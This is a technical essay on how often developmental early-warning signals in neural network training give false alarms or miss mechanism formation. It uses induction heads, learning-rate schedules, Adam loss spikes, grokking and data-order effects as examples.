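# False alarms and missed detections in developmental early-warning signals

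## What a developmental alarm claims, and the two ways it can be wrong

Developmental early-warning signals are quantities that researchers measure repeatedly while a neural network trains, hoping that a sudden change in one will warn them that a new mechanism is forming inside the network. They want this warning partly because networks sometimes acquire an ability within a short stretch of training, and whoever runs the training would like to know beforehand. But a signal can jump when no mechanism is forming, which is a false alarm, and a mechanism can form while the signal barely changes, which is a missed detection. How often each error occurs determines how much evidence a jump, or the absence of one, provides.

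A language model is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so worse predictions give a higher loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples and computes how the loss on that batch would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimizer, a fixed rule, then uses this information to update the weights. The learning rate scales the size of the update, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes over the run. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step, and researchers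 take most of their measurements on checkpoints. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed may pass the same milestone at different steps.

A mechanism here is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation and whose removal changes behaviour in a predicted way. The event is the formation of that mechanism, or of the capability it supports, and it must be dated by a criterion that does not involve the signal. An alarm is the moment when a developmental signal meets a condition fixed in advance, such as crossing a threshold. The condition has to be fixed in advance because anyone looking at a finished curve can find a kink close to something of interest.

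Developmental alarms use three kinds of signal. Loss curves require the least extra work, since every training run records them anyway. Measures of complexity or geometry describe how the loss behaves around the current weights. For example, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is lower when more of the nearby weight settings do equally well. Scores for a known circuit, a group of components that work together, measure how far one mechanism has formed, so they can only be used if someone has already analysed that mechanism in an earlier network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, favour the LLC because it needs no such prior understanding. They add that a detected change still needs to be interpreted. Much of the trouble with false alarms comes from this interpretation.

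### Induction heads, an alarm that was right

The standard example of a correct alarm comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, through training. At each position in the text, a transformer's attention heads give weights to the earlier positions and carry information from them to the current one.

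Two attention heads in different layers make up the mechanism. At each position, the previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends to the position just before and records which token is there. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, A, with the tokens recorded at earlier positions. It attends to the position where A is recorded, which holds B, the token that followed A last time. It then copies B, making B more probable as the next token. The pair therefore completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. A single head could not do this, because its attention depends only on the current token and the attended token, and the mechanism also needs the token *before* the attended one.

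Most abilities have too small an effect to show in a loss averaged over thousands of tokens. This one shows because names and phrases recur constantly in text, so it improves the prediction of many tokens at once. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token of a context with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats; after a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, it was lower by about 0.4. During that window the average loss fell more steeply and then flattened again, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Some tokens became harder to predict, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley".

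The bump counts as a correct alarm because other tests dated the event. Olsson and colleagues scored every head on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only real copying helps, and found that induction heads appeared in the same window as the bump. One-layer models, which cannot build the pair, showed neither the heads nor the bump. When the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could mix in information about the previous token, one-layer models gained the missing ability and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing heads from small attention-only models showed that nearly all of their in-context learning, the gain from having more context, came from the induction heads.

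The learning-rate warm-up alone cannot have produced the bump, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump. The warm-up was a possible cause because the learning rate climbed until 1.5 billion tokens, and the change in the small models came at about 1 to 3 billion.

For large models, the paper reported correlations but did not test the effect of removing heads, so there is less support for its wider thesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads and function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, as distinct though correlated mechanisms. It was right to read the alarm as "induction heads are forming", but reading it as "the mechanism of in-context learning is forming" would be a larger claim with less evidence.

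### The four outcomes, and what it takes to tell them apart

An alarm may or may not be raised, and the event may or may not occur, which gives four possible outcomes. The 2022 paper contains material on all four.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | *Hit.* The loss bump in models with two or more layers, as induction heads form | *False alarm.* A slight kink in the loss after a scheduled cut in weight decay, if a rule had fired on it |
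| **No alarm** | *Missed detection.* The arrival of arithmetic, which the paper expects to be microscopic on the loss curve | *Correct silence.* One-layer models, with no bump and no induction heads |

Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. When the experimenters reduced it at step 4,750, the loss curves of all the small models bent slightly.

Filling in such a table for a real monitor requires a test for the event that is separate from the signal. If the bump itself defined the event, no bump could be a false alarm. The test can also be flawed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an unreviewed single-author preprint, first dated the arrival of copying to the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score. In one publicly released series of checkpoints, a late outlier raised the maximum and distorted the date. A worse problem is that a run in which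 nothing forms also passes half of its own tiny maximum, so no run would count as a negative. Howe replaced the rule with an absolute criterion, an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text at two consecutive evaluations.

An error rate is also close to meaningless without a unit. Howe counts by the run. The monitor may raise one alarm per run, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs (those in which the event never occurs) that set it off. Counting by the measurement gives very different figures. If a rule has a chance *p* of firing falsely at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The small models of 2022 have 200 checkpoints each, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would become about 87% per run. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

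Scoring an alarm also requires a time window. Howe's scoring gives no credit for an alarm after the event, which sets one end of the window. Without a limit at the other end, an alarm at step 10 could count as a hit for whatever forms at step 7,000. One of Howe's rules states that the event will come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. If it came 3,000 steps after, a scorer without a window would record a hit, while a scorer with this one would record a false alarm and a missed detection in the same run. Runs that stop early are also hard to score, because some of them would have reached the event with more training, and an alarm in such a run may have been correct. There can also be more than one event to match. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a task, inferring a rule from examples, that small models learn in several phases with a different circuit in each, so an alarm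 for that task has to be tied to a specific phase.

### Unexplained alarms and false ones

A false alarm is the hardest outcome to confirm, because someone has to establish that no mechanism formed. The usual evidence is that people looked for one and found none.

Failing to find a change can be weak evidence that none occurred. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters and used plateaus in its local learning coefficient (LLC) curve to divide training into five stages. Over the first four stages, they found that the model learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common short sequences, then formed previous-token heads, and then formed induction heads. They found no significant change in the last stage, which covers well over half of the 50,000 training steps, but said that their metrics might have missed developments.

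A later study of the same model, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), estimated complexity separately for each attention head and found a circuit that nobody had identified. Some first-layer heads at first memorized common token sequences on their own, then from around the end of the third stage began to support second-layer heads, one of which matches nested brackets. Cutting that connection raised the loss on nested brackets at the point in training where the hypothesis predicted it would, so the circuit passes the removal test in the definition of a mechanism. It formed in a period already attributed to the induction circuit, so finding one mechanism behind a movement does not show that it was the only one.

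A year later Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped how the heads respond to different kinds of token and noticed a cluster that they named the "spacing fin". It appears to reflect a structure for counting consecutive spaces. As it develops, the fin's second end joins the main body of the map during the same stage for which the first search had found nothing. The fin is better regarded as a candidate mechanism, because the map is a two-dimensional projection that can distort distances and no one has yet fully explained how the counting works.

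A search can also fail because it looks for the wrong implementation. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second way of building induction heads. In this version, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their *position*, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. A monitor that watched only for previous-token heads would miss this mechanism.

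A failed search therefore leaves an alarm unexplained. Calling it false requires positive evidence, which there seem to be two ways to get. One is to identify what else moved the signal and show that it was enough to produce the change. The weight-decay kink is a fair example, since the curves for models of different depths all bent at the step where the schedule changed, though a rerun without that change would be stronger evidence. The other is to train networks in which the mechanism cannot form and see whether the alarm still goes off. Howe did this by removing all repetition from the training data, so that there was nothing to learn induction from, and by using one-layer models.

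Blocked runs of this kind rule out only the mechanism they block. Howe also built an artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful on its own, and trained models on it under conditions where induction could not develop. An alarm tied to the previous-token head went off in those runs. It was false as a warning of induction but correct as a report that a previous-token head had formed. I think "false alarm" therefore has a definite meaning only once the monitor's owner has named the event the alarm is meant to warn of, and that hardly any experiment could refute an alarm for "some new mechanism or other".

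### Warning of an event and registering it

The loss bump was a correct alarm, but it gave no warning because the induction heads were forming while the loss was bending. In Howe's experiment, thirty small transformers trained with the same recipe but different seeds acquired copying between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm on the previous-token head, a precursor that the induction head needs, had a median lead time of 975 steps. The best threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, had a median lead time of 50 steps, and in the worst run it fired 25 steps late, which is strictly a missed detection. Howe calls the loss rule "a nowcast, not a forecast". Yet both alarms ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, so they would have looked interchangeable if only the correlation had been reported.

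Longer lead times may be possible. Hoogland and colleagues found that, in the 3-million-parameter model, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. Wang and colleagues place the start of this gradual change at around step 2,000, while the scores for finished induction heads moved mostly after step 8,500, so the warning could come thousands of steps ahead. But the researchers knew which heads to plot because training was over. A live monitor on the same model would have to watch all 64 pairings of a first-layer head with a second-layer head, and each pairing adds another chance of a false alarm.

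A monitor should also do better than an alarm set for a fixed point in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found, in models of up to 350 million parameters, that batch size and context length predict when induction heads emerge. Howe's measurements on Pythia, a public family of models with saved checkpoints, fit this finding, since five model series with the same batch and context settings all made the jump at about 2.1 billion tokens. An alarm set for 1 billion tokens in each series would have preceded all five jumps by a wide margin without using any signal. A developmental signal can add information about differences that the training settings don't determine, such as the 1,750 steps between the earliest and the latest of Howe's thirty seeds.

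## Loss bumps caused by the learning rate and the optimizer

The loss curve bends when induction heads form, because the model has gained an ability. A change in the learning rate can bend the curve just as sharply without any new ability, and many training runs now deliberately include such a change.

Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the learning rate climbs during a short warm-up, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly, often to zero. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually, so the operator has to fix the length of the run early on. WSD lets the operator postpone that decision until the decay begins. The loss improves slowly while the rate is constant and drops as soon as the decay starts, whereas under a cosine schedule, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows, improvement slows towards the end. *Through the River* (2025)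 notes that the flat stretch before the decay makes it hard to judge how good the model has become. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the loss fell unusually fast would probably go off at the start of the decay in most WSD runs, whether or not a mechanism was forming.

### The river-valley account

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, attribute the drop to the shape of the loss surface. Treating each setting of the weights as a point on a map and the loss as its altitude, they propose that the surface looks like a steep-sided valley with a river along the bottom. The river descends gently, so a model that moves downstream improves slowly.

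Each batch is a sample of the data, so every update contains noise that pushes the weights up the sides of the valley. A high learning rate makes the updates large, so the weights bounce high up the sides but also travel quickly downstream. When the learning rate falls, the weights bounce less and settle near the river, and the loss drops by the height they descend.

The loss therefore has a river component and a hill component. For a simplified surface with a straight river and noise only across it, Wen and colleagues prove that the average hill component is roughly proportional to the current learning rate. The distance travelled downstream is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. If a run lowers its rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of its steps, the decay accounts for only about 11% of the downstream travel (ignoring warm-up), yet it can produce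 the steepest fall in the loss.

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a formula for such a surface, ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x², where y is the position along the river and x is the position across it. The paper calls the second term the thermal loss, because noise in the updates acts on the weights much as heat acts on a particle.

### A worked example with one weight

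A single weight w is enough to derive the hill component. Let the loss be ½hw², where h is the curvature, so the minimum is at w = 0. The exact gradient is hw, but the optimizer receives hw + ξ, where ξ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ². With learning rate η, one update gives

w_new = w − η(hw + ξ) = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ.

Let S be the average of w² once the bouncing has become steady. Squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross term, because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on w. This leaves

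S = (1 − ηh)²S + η²σ².

Since 1 − (1 − ηh)² = ηh(2 − ηh), the solution is S = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average loss is ½hS, so

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)).

With h = σ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an excess loss of about 0.026, and a rate of 0.01 gives about 0.0025. After a cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap to the new level shrinks by about 2% per step, so the loss reaches about 0.003 within 200 steps. On a plot, this is a steep drop followed by a plateau. The model has learned nothing new, since the minimum has not moved and the average weight is zero both before and after the cut.

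When ηh is small, the formula reduces to ησ²/4, so the excess depends on the learning rate and the noise but hardly on the curvature. Wen and colleagues give ησ²/2 for each steep direction, twice as large, but their argument holds as long as the excess is proportional to η. In a network with many steep directions, these small contributions add up.

The example can also include a second weight, along which the loss falls gently and steadily. Each update moves this weight by an amount proportional to η, so cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 slows the real progress tenfold. If the slope is gentle enough, the total loss starts to drop at the same step where this slowdown begins.

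### Tests of the account

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens, and started a second branch at 20 billion tokens in which they lowered the rate over the next 5 billion. For each branch, they measured the loss at points on the straight line between the 20-billion and 25-billion checkpoints. The loss formed a valley along the line for the constant branch and fell smoothly from one end to the other for the decayed branch, and both results fit the account.

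Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the measurement on a language model with about 160 million parameters and an image classifier with only 334,000, and found the same two shapes in both. Wen and colleagues had suggested that the valley comes from the mixture of predictable and unpredictable words in language. That may still be true for language models, but the image classifier shows that a network can have such a valley without training on language. Belloni and colleagues also found that the weights moved in more sharply curved directions early in the decay than late in the constant phase, as expected if they were coming down the valley sides.

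*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) presents two-dimensional slices of the loss surface as strong evidence for the valley. That description seems too strong, because one axis of each slice is the line from the model before the decay to the model after it, and the loss is already known to be lower at the end of that line. The valley also becomes less pronounced as the decay proceeds.

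None of these tests rules out a rival explanation that Schaipp and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Belloni and colleagues summarize it, the loss curve of a large language model closely resembles a bound from convex optimization theory, which deals with bowl-shaped losses. The bound depends on the schedule and does not require a river. Real loss surfaces are not convex, but Belloni and colleagues found that theirs behaved almost as if they were convex along the optimizer's path, which makes the resemblance less surprising. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) suggests that the two explanations are compatible, because the river valley could itself be a long, narrow, convex bowl.

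Someone running a monitor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because under both explanations the schedule causes the drop. If the schedule also predicts the shape of the curve, as Schaipp and colleagues' result suggests, they could subtract the predicted curve and apply the alarm rule to what remains.

### Loss spikes

An operator knows in advance when a learning-rate decay will start, but loss spikes, which are sudden surges that later subside, occur without warning. The loss falls steeply as it recovers from a spike, so a rule that detects rapid improvement could fire during the recovery.

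The one-weight example also explains the simplest kind of spike. Without noise, each update multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is below 1, the weight moves steadily towards the minimum. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. If ηh is above 2, it lands farther away each time, and the loss grows. The curvature limit for a learning rate η is therefore 2/η. Training can cross this limit when the learning rate rises or the weights move into a region of higher curvature.

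In real networks, plain gradient descent tends to increase the largest curvature until it hovers around 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. It suggests that a signal based on curvature will respond to the learning-rate schedule, since a lower learning rate allows higher curvature. Belloni and colleagues found that the largest curvature tended to rise during learning-rate decay in both of their models.

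Most developers train language models with Adam or one of its variants, which give each weight its own step size. Adam maintains a running average m of the weight's gradient and a running average v, the second-moment estimate, of the squared gradient g²:

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam moves each weight by roughly ηm/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, so the effective learning rate is η/√v. β₂, which sets how quickly v forgets old gradients, is usually 0.999, so v averages over about the last thousand steps.

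Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that spikes begin when v stops reflecting the current gradients. They ran Adam on ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges on this function for any learning rate below 2. With Adam at far lower rates, the loss fell steadily and then suddenly spiked. The sequence is as follows:

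1. As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink. The average v shrinks with them, so the effective learning rate η/√v grows.
2. The effective rate reaches the stability limit. Adam's averaging of gradients, known as momentum, raises this limit from 2/h to (2/h)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is the decay rate of m. With β₁ = 0.9 and h = 1 the limit is 38, and the spikes did begin at about 38 for all the learning rates tested.
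3. The weight begins to overshoot and its gradients grow again. But v continues to fall for as long as g² is smaller than v, which still contains the larger gradients of earlier steps. The effective rate therefore rises when it needs to fall.
4. The loss surges. Once g² exceeds v, v starts to recover, though slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, a squared gradient ten times as large as v raises v by only 0.9%. When v has grown enough, the effective rate drops below the limit and the loss can subside.

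*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the second step. On a flat, nearly straight river, momentum speeds up training mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

A competing hypothesis is that spikes occur because the loss surface curves more sharply where the loss is lower. The experiment on ½θ² shows that Adam can spike without a change in curvature. Curvature can still matter in a real network, because the stability limit depends on both the curvature and v. Bai and colleagues report that their mechanism also describes spikes in larger networks, including transformers, and that lowering β₂ reduces them. They also found that the curvature along the gradient predicts the onset of a spike better than the largest curvature does. A monitor could use this measurement to label a coming spike as an optimizer effect,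 but the label would not show whether a mechanism was forming at the same time.

### Oscillations that precede grokking

Grokking is a rise in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has memorized its training examples. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looked for a way to predict grokking with little compute. The study trained small two-layer transformers on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. In one run, the network fitted its training examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to get the unseen ones right.

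The signal is the energy of the oscillation that remains in the training loss over the first 400 steps after the slow trend is filtered out. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the pattern of this energy resembled the pattern of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. If the relationship holds up, it would give a warning thousands of steps in advance.

However, Notsawo and colleagues also found that high learning rates increase the oscillations without producing grokking. The one-weight example shows how this can happen, since any weight with ηh between 1 and 2 jumps from one side of the minimum to the other whatever the network is learning. They add that these extra oscillations appear mostly near a minimum and not necessarily in the early steps, which makes them somewhat less likely to distort the early signal.

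The evidence is also limited to a resemblance between two maps, with no alarm threshold and therefore no false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues count every run that generalizes as grokking, even without a long delay, so the oscillations may predict successful training in general. The settings differ between grid cells and affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the learning rate and weight decay alone might predict grokking equally well. Repeating the experiment with fixed settings and many seeds would show whether the oscillations add any information.

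### A representation signal that jumped within one batch

Signals that don't use the loss can also respond to the optimizer. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes one based on a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its internal layers produce. A small separate model, called a probe, tries to describe the hidden states as ten clusters. It learns a precision β, which is higher when the clusters are tighter. Yang compares β with a critical value,

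β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the hidden states along the direction in which they vary most. Below β_c, all the cluster centres can sit stably at the mean of the data. Above it, that arrangement is unstable and the centres begin to separate. Yang interprets the crossing as the moment when the representation first supports distinct concepts, and tracks log(β/β_c) during training.

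In one test, Yang trained an image network with DINO, a method in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. After two normal passes through the data, Yang removed the averaging, so the teacher copied the student at every step. Within one batch, the signal jumped by 1.90 log-units, from 6.22 to 8.12. It then oscillated by about 2 units in either direction.

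A rise of 1.90 means β/β_c grew by a factor of about 6.7. The probe is unlikely to have caused much of this. It learns log β with an Adam-type optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01, so a single update should move log β by at most a few hundredths. Most of the jump must then come from β_c, which would mean the hidden states spread out by a factor of about 2.6 along their main direction.

A new mechanism is unlikely to explain such a change, because building one takes many coordinated changes to the weights and a single update alters each weight very little. Small changes across many layers can still combine to make the outputs larger, so a change of scale seems the better explanation. Yang did not test this explanation separately, however, and ran the experiment with only one seed. The intervention changed the student's target as well as the averaging, because the teacher copied the student.

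So the jump was probably a false alarm for a new concept, but it was a correct alarm for damage. The network's clustering accuracy stayed below its healthy level for the eight passes after Yang restored the normal training method.

In all 15 of Yang's grokking runs, the signal crossed its threshold within the first 60 steps. Twelve of the networks later grokked. The other three, which Yang trained without weight decay, had not grokked by step 50,000. As an alarm for grokking, the crossing produced twelve hits and three false alarms, so it did not separate the two groups. The signal also ended higher in the three runs that had not grokked.

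Yang argues that the crossing only makes grokking possible, and that weight decay determines how long after the crossing it happens. The average delay ranged from 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 to about 147,000 at 0.1. If Yang is right, the useful part of the forecast comes from a setting the operator chose before training. The three failures are also uncertain negatives, because Yang stopped those runs at 50,000 steps, well before runs with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 typically grokked.

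### Optimizer effects that accompany real learning

The optimizer can both cause a loss bump and help a mechanism form. Notsawo and colleagues describe two earlier findings of this kind. Lewkowycz and colleagues reported one of them in 2020 and named it the catapult. With a large enough learning rate, the loss can rise early in training and then fall once the network reaches a region of lower curvature. This happens because the weights cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

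In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described networks that alternate between stable and unstable training, which they named the slingshot effect. They found that grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots and did not happen without them. This is more relevant to monitoring than the catapult because it connects unstable episodes with a gain in ability. The connection is still only a correlation. The instability may push the network out of a solution that merely memorizes, or a third factor may cause both the instability and the grokking. Even so, dismissing every spike as an optimizer artefact would have meant missing good warnings of grokking in those experiments.

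The loss drop during a learning-rate decay can also reflect real learning. A mechanism might form while the learning rate is constant, when the bouncing hides most of its effect on the loss. The decay would then reveal that effect, but an alarm at that point would come too late to count as a hit.

The model may also learn something during the learning-rate decay. Wen and colleagues constructed an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. Cities where nearly everyone has the same name produced flat directions in the loss, and cities with varied names produced steep ones. The model learned the predictable names while the learning rate was constant, and its probabilities for the varied names improved during the decay. These better probabilities are an improvement, though hardly a new mechanism.

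This also complicates dating the event. Reducing the noise in the weights might push a partly formed mechanism over a fixed threshold, such as Howe's criterion for copying. The schedule would then have moved both the signal and the measured event, so the two would coincide without the signal having predicted the event.

### Forking the run

The most direct way to separate these cases is to fork the run from a checkpoint saved shortly before the bump. The experimenter also restores the optimizer's running averages and the position in the training data. Without the saved averages, Adam would restart with fresh estimates, which could cause a separate disturbance. The two branches train on the same batches in the same order and differ only in their learning-rate schedule. One keeps the original schedule, while the other might, for example, start the decay 5,000 steps later.

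If the bump also arrives 5,000 steps later, the schedule produced it. If it appears at the same batches as before, the cause is more likely to be the data or something the network is learning. The experimenter also needs to test for the mechanism directly on both branches, for example by removing the relevant heads. If the bump moves but the mechanism forms at the same step on both branches, the bump is a poor warning of that mechanism. The weight-decay kink in Olsson and colleagues' loss curves still needs a rerun, which could use the same procedure.

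Wen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment already had this form, with a constant-rate branch and a decay branch starting from the same checkpoint. They used the branches to examine the loss surface, not to look for mechanisms. With WSD, further forks take fairly little extra compute because operators often save the pre-decay checkpoint to resume training from it.

A lower learning rate also slows real learning. Suppose a mechanism would form 500 steps after the fork at a rate of 0.1. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, as in Wen and colleagues' theory, a branch running at 0.01 would need 5,000 steps. An experimenter who stopped both branches after 1,000 steps would wrongly conclude that the lower rate had prevented the mechanism from forming. Plotting the results against the summed learning rate as well as the step number helps avoid this mistake. On the river-valley account,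 settling depends on the current rate and real progress depends on the sum. Wen and colleagues proved this only for a simplified form of gradient descent, so with Adam the match would be approximate.

Raising the learning rate again is a second check. In the one-weight example, returning from 0.01 to 0.1 restores nearly all of the excess loss within about 20 steps. A mechanism that formed while the rate was lower should remain after the increase, even if the added noise weakens its effect. Wen and colleagues' variant of WSD raises the rate after each decay and continues from the decayed weights, so an experimenter could measure a mechanism before and after the increase without designing a new schedule.

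For a spike, the experimenter can lower the learning rate or β₂ on one branch for the few hundred steps around it. If the mechanism still forms on time without the spike, the spike was incidental. If suppressing the spike repeatedly prevents the mechanism or delays it by more than the lower learning rate can explain, the instability probably helped produce it. This comparison needs several seeds and some unchanged branches, because small numerical differences alone may make two continuations from the same checkpoint drift apart.

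## Loss bumps caused by data order and data mixture

Both branches of a learning-rate fork train on the same batches, so the fork cannot isolate the batches' effect on the loss curve. Training programs usually record the loss on each batch just before the model learns from it, so the curve reflects changes in both the model and the text.

Let L(w, B) be the loss of a network with weights w on batch B. Between two consecutive steps, the recorded loss changes by

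L(w₂, B₂) − L(w₁, B₁) = [L(w₂, B₂) − L(w₁, B₂)] + [L(w₁, B₂) − L(w₁, B₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the update. The second compares two batches on the same network. If the new batch is much easier to predict, the second bracket is negative and the curve dips, though the network has learned nothing.

### Easy batches and planned changes of mixture

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes faint dips in the training loss of a 12-billion-parameter model aimed at programming. Its developers cut long documents into pieces of 8,192 tokens, and some pieces were identical. They sorted the pieces by a hash, a number computed from the content, which put identical pieces side by side. Each of the three training phases used 16 equal shards of data, and the duplicates fell at roughly the same place in every shard, so the loss curve has 16 dips per phase. The developers found no measurable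 effect on training and left the duplicates in. A rule sensitive enough to flag these dips could have raised 48 false alarms in this run.

The developers also deliberately changed the mixture of text twice. The share of code rose from 23% to 42% and then to 59%, while web text fell from 70% to 44% and then to 23%. Mathematics made up most of the rest. As an illustration, if the model's loss stayed at 2.4 nats on web text, 1.0 on code and 1.4 on mathematics, the average would be about 2.0 nats in the first phase, 1.7 in the second and 1.4 in the third. The recorded loss would drop by about 0.3 nats at each boundary even though the weights stayed the same. The real curve also changes visibly at the boundaries. The learning rate starts to decay at the second one, so two ordinary causes act at the same step.

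A planned increase in batch size can also cause spikes in the loss curve. *COPUS* (2026) attributes these spikes to the learning rate rising with the batch size while Adam's running average still reflects the earlier gradients.

A fixed held-out set, which is text kept out of training and identical at every measurement, removes the second bracket. It would erase Mellum 2's periodic dips and the arithmetical part of the steps between phases. It doesn't remove the first bracket, which also depends on the training data. After a switch to more code, the updates favour code, so held-out loss may start to fall faster on code while it stalls or rises on web text. If the held-out set mixes the two, their proportions in the set determine which way the average loss curve bends. Using a separate held-out set for each kind of text separates these changes, but a faster fall on code could still come from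 either more training on code or a new mechanism. Held-out loss also rises when an update damages the weights, and falls when the learning rate decays.

### Fifty runs with different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained the small Pythia models with new seeds to measure how much chance affects training. The 45 new runs and 5 existing ones give ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Every run takes 143,000 steps over the same 300-billion-token collection and has 154 checkpoints. Because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, a new seed changes the contents of the sequences, their order and the initial weights.

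The runs mostly agreed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to improve at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, as did the scores of probes that read grammatical and semantic information from the hidden states. Most probe scores levelled off by about step 10,000. The paper calls steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical one. A heading places most of the improvement in the later phase, but the text beneath it and most of the measurements place it in the earlier one. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every model size except 410 million parameters.

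Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes. Spikes therefore accompanied failed training in this collection, although two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The other 48 runs went through their learning phases without a spike, so the absence of a spike is not evidence that nothing is forming.

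To test whether the outliers could be identified from the weights alone, van der Wal's team computed 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights and how much they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats the measurements as the product of a system moving between a few unobserved states. The model assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, and a run's path through them is its "training map". Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier state.

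The outliers left the normal path long before their accuracy suffered, but the researchers detected this with a model fitted to complete runs. A regression predicting final accuracy from the number of checkpoints spent in each state explained 99% of the variance at 410 million parameters, largely by separating the two failed runs from the eight healthy ones. At the other four sizes it explained between 3% and 75%, with an average of 46%. Since the five counts must add up to 154, only four are independent, and four unrelated predictors fitted to ten runs would explain 4/9, or 44%, on average. There is therefore little sign that the maps predict accuracy among healthy runs. To make a reliable prediction from part of a run, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

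The changes of state in healthy runs are also hard to interpret. In the 160-million-parameter models, the first change came at step 2,000 for every seed. According to the paper, the learning-rate warm-up ends at about the same step, so the schedule could have caused the change. The paper acknowledges that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal much about when circuits form.

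### Data order or initial weights?

Runs that differ in both data order and initial weights cannot show which one changed a curve. The PolyPythias release therefore includes six more runs at 160 million parameters, three intended to vary only the data order and three only the initial weights. The initial-weight runs do not work as described. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared the released checkpoints and found that these runs' weights differed from the original run's at step 0, as expected, but matched them exactly at step 1, apparently because the training code had reset them. The data-order runs do share the original's initial weights and use different orders, though not the ones the release describes.

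*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contribute most to learning at each stage. It suggested that data order matters somewhat more than initialization, but the runs meant to test initialization all started from the same weights, which undermines the comparison. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) crossed every initialization seed with every data-order seed and found that the two contributed similar amounts of variation to final performance. Its initialization seeds changed only the starting weights of a final classification layer, so the result may not carry over to bumps in pretraining.

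The faulty runs still show how easily training runs diverge from one another. They had the same starting weights and data order as the original, but by the end of training they were about as far from it as runs with a different data order. Tang and colleagues traced the difference to one gradient, computed on the discarded weights, that had stayed in Adam's running averages.

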